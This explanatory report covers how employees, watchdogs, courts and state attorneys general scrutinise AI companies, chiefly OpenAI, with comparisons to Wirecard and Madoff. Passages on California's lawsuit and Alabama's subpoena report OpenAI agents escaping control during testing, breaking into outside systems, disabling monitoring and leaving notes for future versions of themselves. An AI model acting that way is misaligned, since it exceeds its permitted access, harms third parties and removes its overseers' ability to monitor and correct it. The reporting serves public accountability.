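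Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to agree on limits to models that are hard to monitor. He says board members and senior executives knew of this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

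The three also deny being the source for a September 1 article in The Information that reported concerns about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They say the leak damaged their efforts to reach an agreement between companies.

On October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, and had set the messages to disappear. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs, and that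 police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room used by executives.

The two accounts conflict less than the public argument suggests. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR, or somebody else, more than the job allows. The researchers write that OpenAI was making up its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so each side may sincerely believe its own version of the rules. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because OpenAI cannot read them and the researchers cannot produce them to show that they were harmless.

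OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the information, since a description could reveal it. But outsiders then have to take either the company's word or the researchers'. An independent person with access to the evidence, such as an arbitrator, could judge the matter without making the evidence public.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether OpenAI dismissed safety staff in retaliation. The company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, notes that these details come from his side. OpenAI later dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague and that she called the accusation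 "absolutely false". Repeated dismissals are a reason for suspicion, but safety staff handle sensitive information and disagree with management more than most employees do, so some would get into trouble even at a company that never retaliated.

Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to outsiders. The three argue that if conduct that was normal in September led to dismissal in October, nobody at OpenAI can tell what is allowed. Careful people will then avoid anything that might not be. No one has measured this effect, which is hard to observe because employees rarely say that they have decided not to talk.

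The firings came at an awkward time for OpenAI. On September 12, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings came two days after the signing. They conclude that OpenAI polices its safety staff better than its own behaviour. Koch campaigns for whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, but the dates are not in dispute.

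Whether OpenAI keeps its promise about outside evaluators depends on what access METR and similar groups get from now on. Firing three people doesn't in itself break that promise. In late October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks.

### Employees who campaign in the open

Some employees have pressed their companies without revealing any secrets. In 2026, more than 1,000 people at AI companies backed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, including 394 at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues' count. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, which showed outsiders that he was not simply a disgruntled former employee.

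Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that such employees have changed company policy. After some researchers openly criticised a political group that favoured the AI industry, Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

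Employees have this influence because top researchers are scarce and could easily move to a rival. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI companies' chief executives must take safety seriously to keep these researchers. But executives had other reasons to change course. Voters had grown more hostile to AI and the agent incidents had drawn attention, so some regulation looked inevitable. OpenAI says it bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Employees plausibly influenced these decisions, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the other factors.

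An open campaign with a thousand signatures can show the public that many experts are worried, and a company cannot easily call all of them ignorant. But unlike whistleblowing, it doesn't reveal which test somebody skipped. Influence that comes from being hard to replace also protects a famous researcher much better than a contractor or a junior employee.

### Whom the law protects

No single law covers AI employees who speak out. Several laws each protect certain people when they report certain things to certain recipients.

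| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and colleagues who can investigate |
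| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected securities fraud and a few related crimes | Federal agencies, Congress and superiors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress and superiors |
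| EU Whistleblower Directive, together with the AI Act | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |

SB 53's whistleblower protection sets a high threshold for the dangers it covers. They must involve a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A chatbot encouraging self-harm might not qualify. The protection also excludes many people who could notice a problem, such as engineers without safety duties and contractors. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

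SB 53 protects employees who report broken safety promises more than it first appears to. The AI Whistleblower Initiative warned in 2025 that reporting a breach of a company's own safety framework would generally not be protected, because the framework was not law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a safety employee who tells the attorney general that the company skipped a promised test can now argue that the company broke the act. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected law-breaking to a government agency or a superior.

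The federal bill would cover more people, including contractors. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with some support from both parties, but Transformer judged in late 2025 that new federal protection was unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI. Iskander Haykel of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that conventional categories, such as public health, might not clearly cover unusual dangers like an AI system's power to persuade people. In the meantime, employees of publicly traded companies have some federal protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. Anthropic's employees can now rely on that law because the company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, as Scripps News reported, but OpenAI's employees generally cannot because their company is still private.

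None of the three American measures protects employees' disclosures to reporters. Boeing fired two of its auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak controls over its accounts. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against the auditors because Sarbanes-Oxley lists who may receive a protected report, and newspapers are not on the list. The auditors argued that a news story could bring the information to Congress, but the court did not accept that this was enough.

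Lawmakers have a reason for listing who can receive protected reports. An agency can investigate a report in private and keep a trade secret, whereas a newspaper story cannot be undone if the employee turns out to be wrong. But the list also means that employees are safest when they report to recipients who may do nothing. Informal public scrutiny depends on employees going to people who publish, which carries the greatest risk.

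European law goes further and lets employees go public if they have reported to the authorities and no appropriate action follows in time, usually within three months. They may also go public immediately if they have good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would bring no action or lead to retaliation. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a secure channel for reports. These rules help people who work for AI companies in Europe, but people in the United States make most decisions about frontier models.

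None of these laws clearly covers talking to an outside evaluator such as METR. METR is neither an authority nor the employee's superior, and a private message to it is not a disclosure to the public. Korbak also says he was doing his job when he talked to METR, and he did not claim to be reporting misconduct. Whistleblower laws were written for people who accuse their employer, and they offer little protection to someone fired over ordinary cooperation with an outsider.

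### The companies' case for secrecy

Some of AI companies' secrets are worth keeping. A leaked design could help a rival, a foreign government or a criminal group build a dangerous model with fewer safeguards. Details of a safety system can be sensitive too. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, though METR had not checked the fixes. Publishing the weaknesses before they were fixed would have helped anyone trying to get around the monitoring.

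Leaks can also damage trust within a team. If researchers expect their messages to appear in a newspaper, they may stop writing down their doubts, and both managers and later investigators would lose useful evidence. Transformer reports that executives also worry that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Korbak and colleagues wanted more openness but still complained about the Astra leak, which gives these worries some support.

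These arguments justify protecting particular kinds of information, but they do little to justify OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, which banned even criticism based entirely on public facts and barred signers from disclosing that the agreements existed. A former employee's opinion that OpenAI was careless would not have helped a rival build a better model. Secrecy about whether a company ran a promised test is also hard to defend on security grounds, since the company can usually confirm that the test took place without revealing how to build the model.

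The hard cases lie between these, where the evidence of a danger is itself sensitive. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, an outside expert may need to know something about the design to judge the risk. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules on which evaluators employees may contact, what they may share and which messaging apps they may use would protect designs better than a vague demand for trust, and an arbitrator could decide whether an employee had broken them.

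## How does legal exposure help or hinder scrutiny?

An AI company can sue outside critics, demand their documents or close their accounts, though it cannot fire them. Outsiders can take what they find to officials who can sue the company or order it to produce records. OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics in 2025, and state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026.

### What it costs to be sued

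In the United States, a company that sues a critic for defamation generally has to prove that the statement was false. A company as well known as OpenAI would probably also have to prove that the critic knew it was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The Supreme Court set that standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. A US watchdog that made an honest mistake about a safety test would therefore rarely lose a case over it. English law is harsher on critics, who have to prove that the accusation is true or find another defence, although a company must first show serious financial loss.

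Trade-secret law is a greater risk for critics who publish leaked documents, because a company can sue anyone who discloses a secret knowing it was obtained improperly. But in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public matter and had no part in recording it. A newspaper that receives a leaked test result could make a similar argument, though a volunteer who urged an employee to copy the file would have a weaker defense.

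Critics can rarely afford to defend a lawsuit, even one they would win. Suppose a watchdog with a budget of $500,000 a year publishes an accurate report, and a lawsuit over it would cost $1 million to defend through trial. The watchdog has a 95 percent chance of winning and would owe $2 million in damages if it lost. Its expected damages are only $100,000, but it would have to pay the $1 million in legal fees even if it won, because each side in the United States normally pays its own lawyers. It would run out of money before the trial. If the watchdog sees a one-in-five chance of such a suit, publishing has an expected cost of $220,000, and the report brings in no money to offset it.

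A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit that mainly serves to burden a speaker. More than 35 US states have laws against them. California's lets a defendant ask the court early on to strike out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The exchange of documents normally stops while the court decides, and a company suing a critic has to show that it would probably win. If it can't, it pays the critic's legal fees. The European Union adopted a directive against cross-border SLAPPs in 2024.

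Two suits by Elon Musk's social media company X show how much the outcome can depend on where a company sues. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hate speech on the platform. X relied largely on its terms of service, which forbid automated collection of posts. A federal judge in California dismissed the case under the state's anti-SLAPP law in March 2024, writing that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X also sued the watchdog Media Matters in a federal court in Texas, where judges do not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, and that case went ahead. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that the group's legal fees from this and related disputes had reached about $15 million.

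Neither suit concerned AI, and X merged with xAI only in 2025. Suits by frontier AI companies against critics of their safety practices are hard to find. xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and a rival, OpenAI, but over trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, the judge in the OpenAI case described asking an applicant about past projects as a "routine" part of hiring. A reporter who interviews a former engineer might make a similar argument. Counting suits also misses private threats, such as the lawyers' letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Outsiders learn of such threats only if the recipient discloses them.

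### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). It sent the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. A subpoena orders someone to hand over documents or testify, and that person need not be a party to the case.

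One was Encode, a small group that had criticised the restructuring and helped draft California's SB 53. In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). Calvin says a sheriff's deputy brought his to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin says OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also used the subpoena to ask about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk.

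The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. OpenAI served two 15-page subpoenas, one on the group and one on Johnston personally, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025). OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Had Johnston complied, OpenAI could have learned which former employees were talking to the group.

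Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were a normal way to find out whether Musk or other competitors were backing the critics, and noted that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told The Decoder that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who funds them. Kwon also found it suspicious that The Midas Project had appeared around the time Musk sued. According to Futurism, Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. Musk first sued at the end of February 2024, and the group did begin at about that time, but this is weak evidence of a connection. Johnston had also publicly criticised Musk's xAI as far worse than OpenAI.

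OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding, because a rival secretly paying for a campaign against the restructuring could have mattered in court. But one question about money would have been enough, and Johnston says he would gladly have answered it. It is hard to see how messages to lawmakers about a transparency bill would have helped OpenAI against Musk. Another recipient, the campaign group Ekō, had already told OpenAI who funded it and had put up a Times Square billboard mocking Musk as a king. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

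No court seems to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. Calvin wrote that Encode refused in writing to hand over its private messages and that OpenAI never replied. The closest ruling was about other evidence. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in late August 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from seeking more material on Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and on Meta's possible part in it. A court had thrown out Musk's claims by June 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, 2026), so a ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas is now unlikely.

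The subpoenas did harm without a ruling. Johnston reported that insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after reading about its part in the case. Liability insurance pays for lawyers, so a small group without it must pay the full cost of any future lawsuit. Anti-SLAPP laws offer little help because they let courts strike out claims, and a subpoena to a third party is not a claim. The recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, but has to pay a lawyer to do so.

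Neither group went silent. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law a few months later. Calvin kept his subpoena quiet for about two months, but he says in a post thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15* that he did not want to distract from SB 53 before the governor signed it. However, these are groups that chose to speak, and one that had dropped a project after receiving a subpoena, or after reading about someone else's, would be unlikely to announce it.

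### Testing a model against the company's terms

Researchers usually have to accept a chatbot's terms of service before they can test it. These terms commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards, which researchers have to attempt to find out whether the safeguards work. A breach gives the company grounds to close the researcher's account, which it can do without going to court.

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with the help of volunteers. Facebook cited users' privacy and its obligations under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the FTC replied that the agreement did not require this. The AI company Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator could produce near-copies of film scenes.

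Criminal law is less of a danger to researchers than it used to be. The Supreme Court narrowed the main US computer-crime law in 2021, and the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. But security research means looking for ways to break into a system, so a researcher who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not be covered. In 2024, US copyright officials declined to create an exemption for research into AI bias and similar faults, partly because they thought the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service.

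*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows the usual rules on disclosing flaws. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

To distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers, the proposal would have an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or would give suspended users an appeal. If the company picks the researchers instead, they depend on its goodwill, much as METR did at OpenAI. A voluntary promise also protects them only as long as the company keeps it, which is why some researchers want a law.

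The volunteers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki largely avoided this problem. They read pages and logs on a website OpenAI didn't run, so the company had no account to close. Researchers are legally safest when the public evidence is outside the company's own service, but they cannot use that evidence to test what a model would do.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

US consumer-protection law forbids statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and the FTC and state attorneys general can sue over such statements. Evidence can contradict a factual claim such as "We test our models in isolated environments", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. Breaking a promise is not automatically illegal, because a company that promises a test and later skips it has not necessarily deceived anyone, unless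 it never meant to run the test or went on advertising it afterwards.

Critics who notice that a company has breached its safety framework usually cannot sue. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private person sue only if they lost money or property because of the conduct. A volunteer who compares a system card with a safety framework has lost neither, so they have to persuade the attorney general to act. Shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements, but only if the statements mattered to investors.

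Newer laws remove some of these difficulties by making safety promises compulsory. Parts of SB 53 apply to every developer that trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing power, but its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
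| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| What the developer must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
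| Who can sue for the fine | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Under SB 53, a developer must follow its framework and may not make misleading statements about whether it does. It can black out trade secrets and security details in the published version, but must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can therefore check the company's conduct against a document it is legally required to follow.

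The duty to report incidents helps outsiders less, because the reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. Members of the public can also submit reports, so a volunteer who finds signs of a serious incident has an official place to send them.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model generally counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED reported in July 2026 that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law. The narrow definition helps explain why, since the attack injured nobody and grew out of a hacking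 test.

OpenAI's view of SB 53 has changed. In 2025 Kwon said the company had not opposed the law and had only sent comments about aligning it with other standards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did lobby against it, but asked for it to go further after the Hugging Face attack. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

Some companies challenge disclosure duties in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to describe their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech. A district court refused to block the law, and the Open Markets Institute has joined a brief urging the appeals court to do the same. If xAI wins on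 free speech, developers might use the same argument against the duty to publish a safety framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

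OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for a long time. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it.

This reply is a reasonable defence if the framework always meant what OpenAI says it meant. But if a company can settle ambiguities in its own favour, in a document it publishes on the day of release, it can adjust a rule to fit the product. SB 53 allows developers to change their frameworks if they publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI had explained the old rule or made a new one. SB 53 also excuses statements about compliance that a company makes in good faith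 and on reasonable grounds, which would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public.

California has not announced any action over the complaint. The attorney general's office may have examined the claim privately and dismissed it, or may never have looked at it. The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court itself.

A fine would not have hurt OpenAI much. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. If leaving out a safeguard let such a company release a model a week early and earn an extra $5 million, it would profit from breaking the law even if it were certain to be fined. A finding that the company broke the law might still matter more than the fine, because customers, insurers and other plaintiffs could cite it.

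### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

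OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports and new safeguards OpenAI had produced since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total. If it counted every misleading message that reached a customer, they could owe far more. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson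 & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

Much of the complaint's introduction repeats what Hugging Face and OpenAI had already published about the attack. According to the complaint, "OpenAI and third parties" found other incidents. The informational websites it mentions probably include the German wiki that volunteers discovered. Boone notes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents could switch off its monitoring.

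OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). About two-thirds of the cases had therefore stayed private after months of attention from reporters, volunteers and Congress. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the company and the state may count differently. Still, the investigators, whose questions OpenAI had to take seriously, learned more than public scrutiny had revealed.

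Subpoena power did not get the state everything it wanted. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and censored copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Now that the state has sued, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more.

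The complaint also says OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's July statement about its own security team. Witnesses under oath could explain the difference.

Outsiders probably helped bring about the suit, but it is hard to tell how much. Bonta's investigation became public in early September, just after the volunteers and Reuters published their findings about the wiki. Yet he said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The attack on Hugging Face might have led to a lawsuit even without the volunteers' work.

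The suit could make companies more reluctant to disclose incidents, since a detailed report can be used as evidence against the developer that publishes it. But Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing other incidents. Companies will have a reason to publish more if the court treats those undisclosed incidents as the more serious fault, and less if it relies mainly on the ones OpenAI disclosed.

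### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama moved earlier and relied more openly on published work. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, dated August 20, uses the state's law against deceptive trade practices. It defines the incident by citing two public documents, OpenAI's July post and Hugging Face's technical timeline, and makes 16 requests, due September 14. One request quotes a July Reuters story, based on unnamed sources, that said OpenAI's agents had left notes apparently meant for future versions of themselves. The state could therefore demand the records behind a claim that Reuters' readers could not check.

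The subpoena also asked for documents on any other break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Alabama issued it two weeks before the public learned about the German wiki and five weeks before Australia announced the intrusion into its Medicare portal. The request covered at least the Medicare case, which OpenAI had already discovered. Whether OpenAI told Alabama about it is not public.

Another request was for OpenAI to name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Investigators could find valuable witnesses this way, but employees who had complained quietly might not want their employer to draw up such a list.

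### When a public finding acquires legal force

A public finding is most likely to have legal consequences when it contradicts a specific statement or shows a breach of a written duty, and an official with the power to act does so. The Hugging Face attack had a victim, a police report and safety claims to compare it with. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on a written duty, but the wording was ambiguous and no official publicly took up the complaint. Meta broke no obvious law when it entered a special model on a public leaderboard.

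Serious harm to consumers gives officials a stronger reason to act. At least eight states have already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. Florida's attorney general also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which would put part of the loss on the person who makes the decisions, as deterrence requires. Most states elect their attorneys general, who may prefer cases that voters understand to disputes over the wording of a safety framework.

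Outsiders can also point an official to a power the official already has. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that California's attorney general could investigate OpenAI's restructuring because he supervises charitable assets. Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, found that a stock-market filing by the chip company Cerebras disclosed holdings by Altman and other current or former OpenAI leaders. In a letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta, reported by ArcaMax, the coalition called OpenAI's dealings with Cerebras "evidence of self-dealing" and named the section of California law it thought applied, but the letter did not oblige him to act.

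In 2025 Bonta let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead only after the company signed a binding agreement on safety and security, which requires an internal committee to review each model. The campaigners had wanted more, and their pressure was only one of several influences on his decision. Still, the agreement turned a voluntary safety practice into a legal duty. Outsiders can do little to check whether OpenAI complies, because the committee's decisions are not public.

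## How long must scrutiny last to change a company?

Unlike a binding agreement with an attorney general, which stays in force after newspapers lose interest, a concession to critics lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, so somebody has to keep checking. Two financial frauds show how long such work can take and how it can harm the people who do it.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German card payment processor, collapsed in June 2020, a little over five years after Financial Times reporter Dan McCrum began publishing articles questioning its accounts. In February 2016, two short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, anonymously accused it of money laundering. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by investigating them for market manipulation. Anyone who had shorted the shares at around €40 when the articles began was down about €150 a share by September 2018, when Wirecard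 joined the index of Germany's largest listed companies.

The evidence improved when Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, supplied documents about an internal investigation into forged contracts. The Financial Times published the story in January 2019. BaFin again took the company's side. In February it banned new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, his colleague Stefania Palma and several short sellers. The newspaper also had to hire an outside law firm to examine Wirecard's claim that the paper's reporters had colluded with short sellers. The firm found no evidence that they had.

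In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard had inflated its sales and profits in Dubai and Ireland. Under pressure from investors, the board hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the business. Wirecard's regular auditor, Ernst & Young, had approved the accounts for about a decade. Then it asked two banks in the Philippines directly about €1.9 billion that Wirecard supposedly kept there, and the banks said the documents recording those deposits were false.

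An auditor finally settled the matter by asking a bank a question that journalists had no right to ask. The journalists had kept people suspicious until then. Prosecutors dropped the case against the two reporters only after the collapse.

### Madoff

Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, first warned the SEC about the fund manager Bernard Madoff in May 2000. His employer had asked him to match Madoff's steady returns, and he concluded they were impossible. Madoff hardly ever reported a losing month, and his supposed strategy would have needed more options than the exchange had outstanding. Markopolos wrote again in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008. His 2005 submission, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

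The SEC opened an investigation of Madoff in 2006 but closed it without finding the fraud. Its inspector general later concluded that the staff had caught him in contradictions but never checked with an independent party whether his trades had taken place. They had also given Markopolos's warnings less weight because he was neither an employee nor an investor.

None of Markopolos's submissions to the SEC ended Madoff's fraud. During the 2008 financial crisis, investors asked for about $7 billion back and Madoff could not pay. He confessed to his sons, who reported him, and the FBI arrested him on December 11. His customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. Markopolos had pursued the case without pay for more than eight years, when the SEC could reward only tips about insider trading.

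Markopolos was as persistent as the Financial Times, but he relied mainly on one agency and had no other recourse when it failed. *Barron's* and a trade publication did print doubts about Madoff in 2001, with little effect. The Financial Times published its reporting, so investors could read it and put pressure on the board despite BaFin's hostility.

The chance of success also depends on how likely the watcher is to give up. Suppose scrutiny has a 20 percent chance of success each year, and the watcher has a 10 percent chance of quitting after each failed year. The chance that scrutiny eventually succeeds is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 71 percent. If the watcher depends on short grants and has a 50 percent chance of quitting after each failed year, the chance of eventual success falls to 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33 percent.

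Even persistent scrutiny may be too slow for AI, because companies release many generations of models in five years. Anthropic (2026) describes the same problem in its own safety research, where more powerful models are already available by the time a long laboratory trial of a model's biological abilities is finished.

### The Transparency Index

Broken promises by AI companies are often easier to spot than hidden fraud, but somebody has to check again after public attention fades. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best record of what happens when researchers check again. The index is meant both to measure what developers share and to encourage them to share more (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). Its 100 indicators, worth one point each, cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself (such as its abilities and risks), and how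 people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 7 companies, and the researchers for the other 6 |

Scores rose in 2024 mainly because the researchers asked companies to write their own reports. Each company then published previously undisclosed information on about 17 indicators on average. Some of this was easy to disclose, such as the fact that a company did not use human labour to create its training data.

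The later fall looks worse than it was, partly because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025 and made several others stricter. A fairer comparison uses the six companies that appear in all three editions. Their average rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, but the small Israeli developer AI21 Labs accounts for nearly all of the gain. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged about 38 in both years. After two years of grading, the large developers seem to be roughly where they started, although the tougher criteria may hide some improvement.

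Meta and OpenAI led these six companies in 2023 and came last in 2025. Meta's score went from 54 to 60 and then to 31, and OpenAI's from 48 to 49 and then to 35. Both still submitted reports in 2025, so refusal to take part doesn't explain the drop. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped listing the kinds of behaviour it restricts in its models. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and it said far less about how it enforces its usage rules than it had for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues connect such changes with AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason not to describe their training data.

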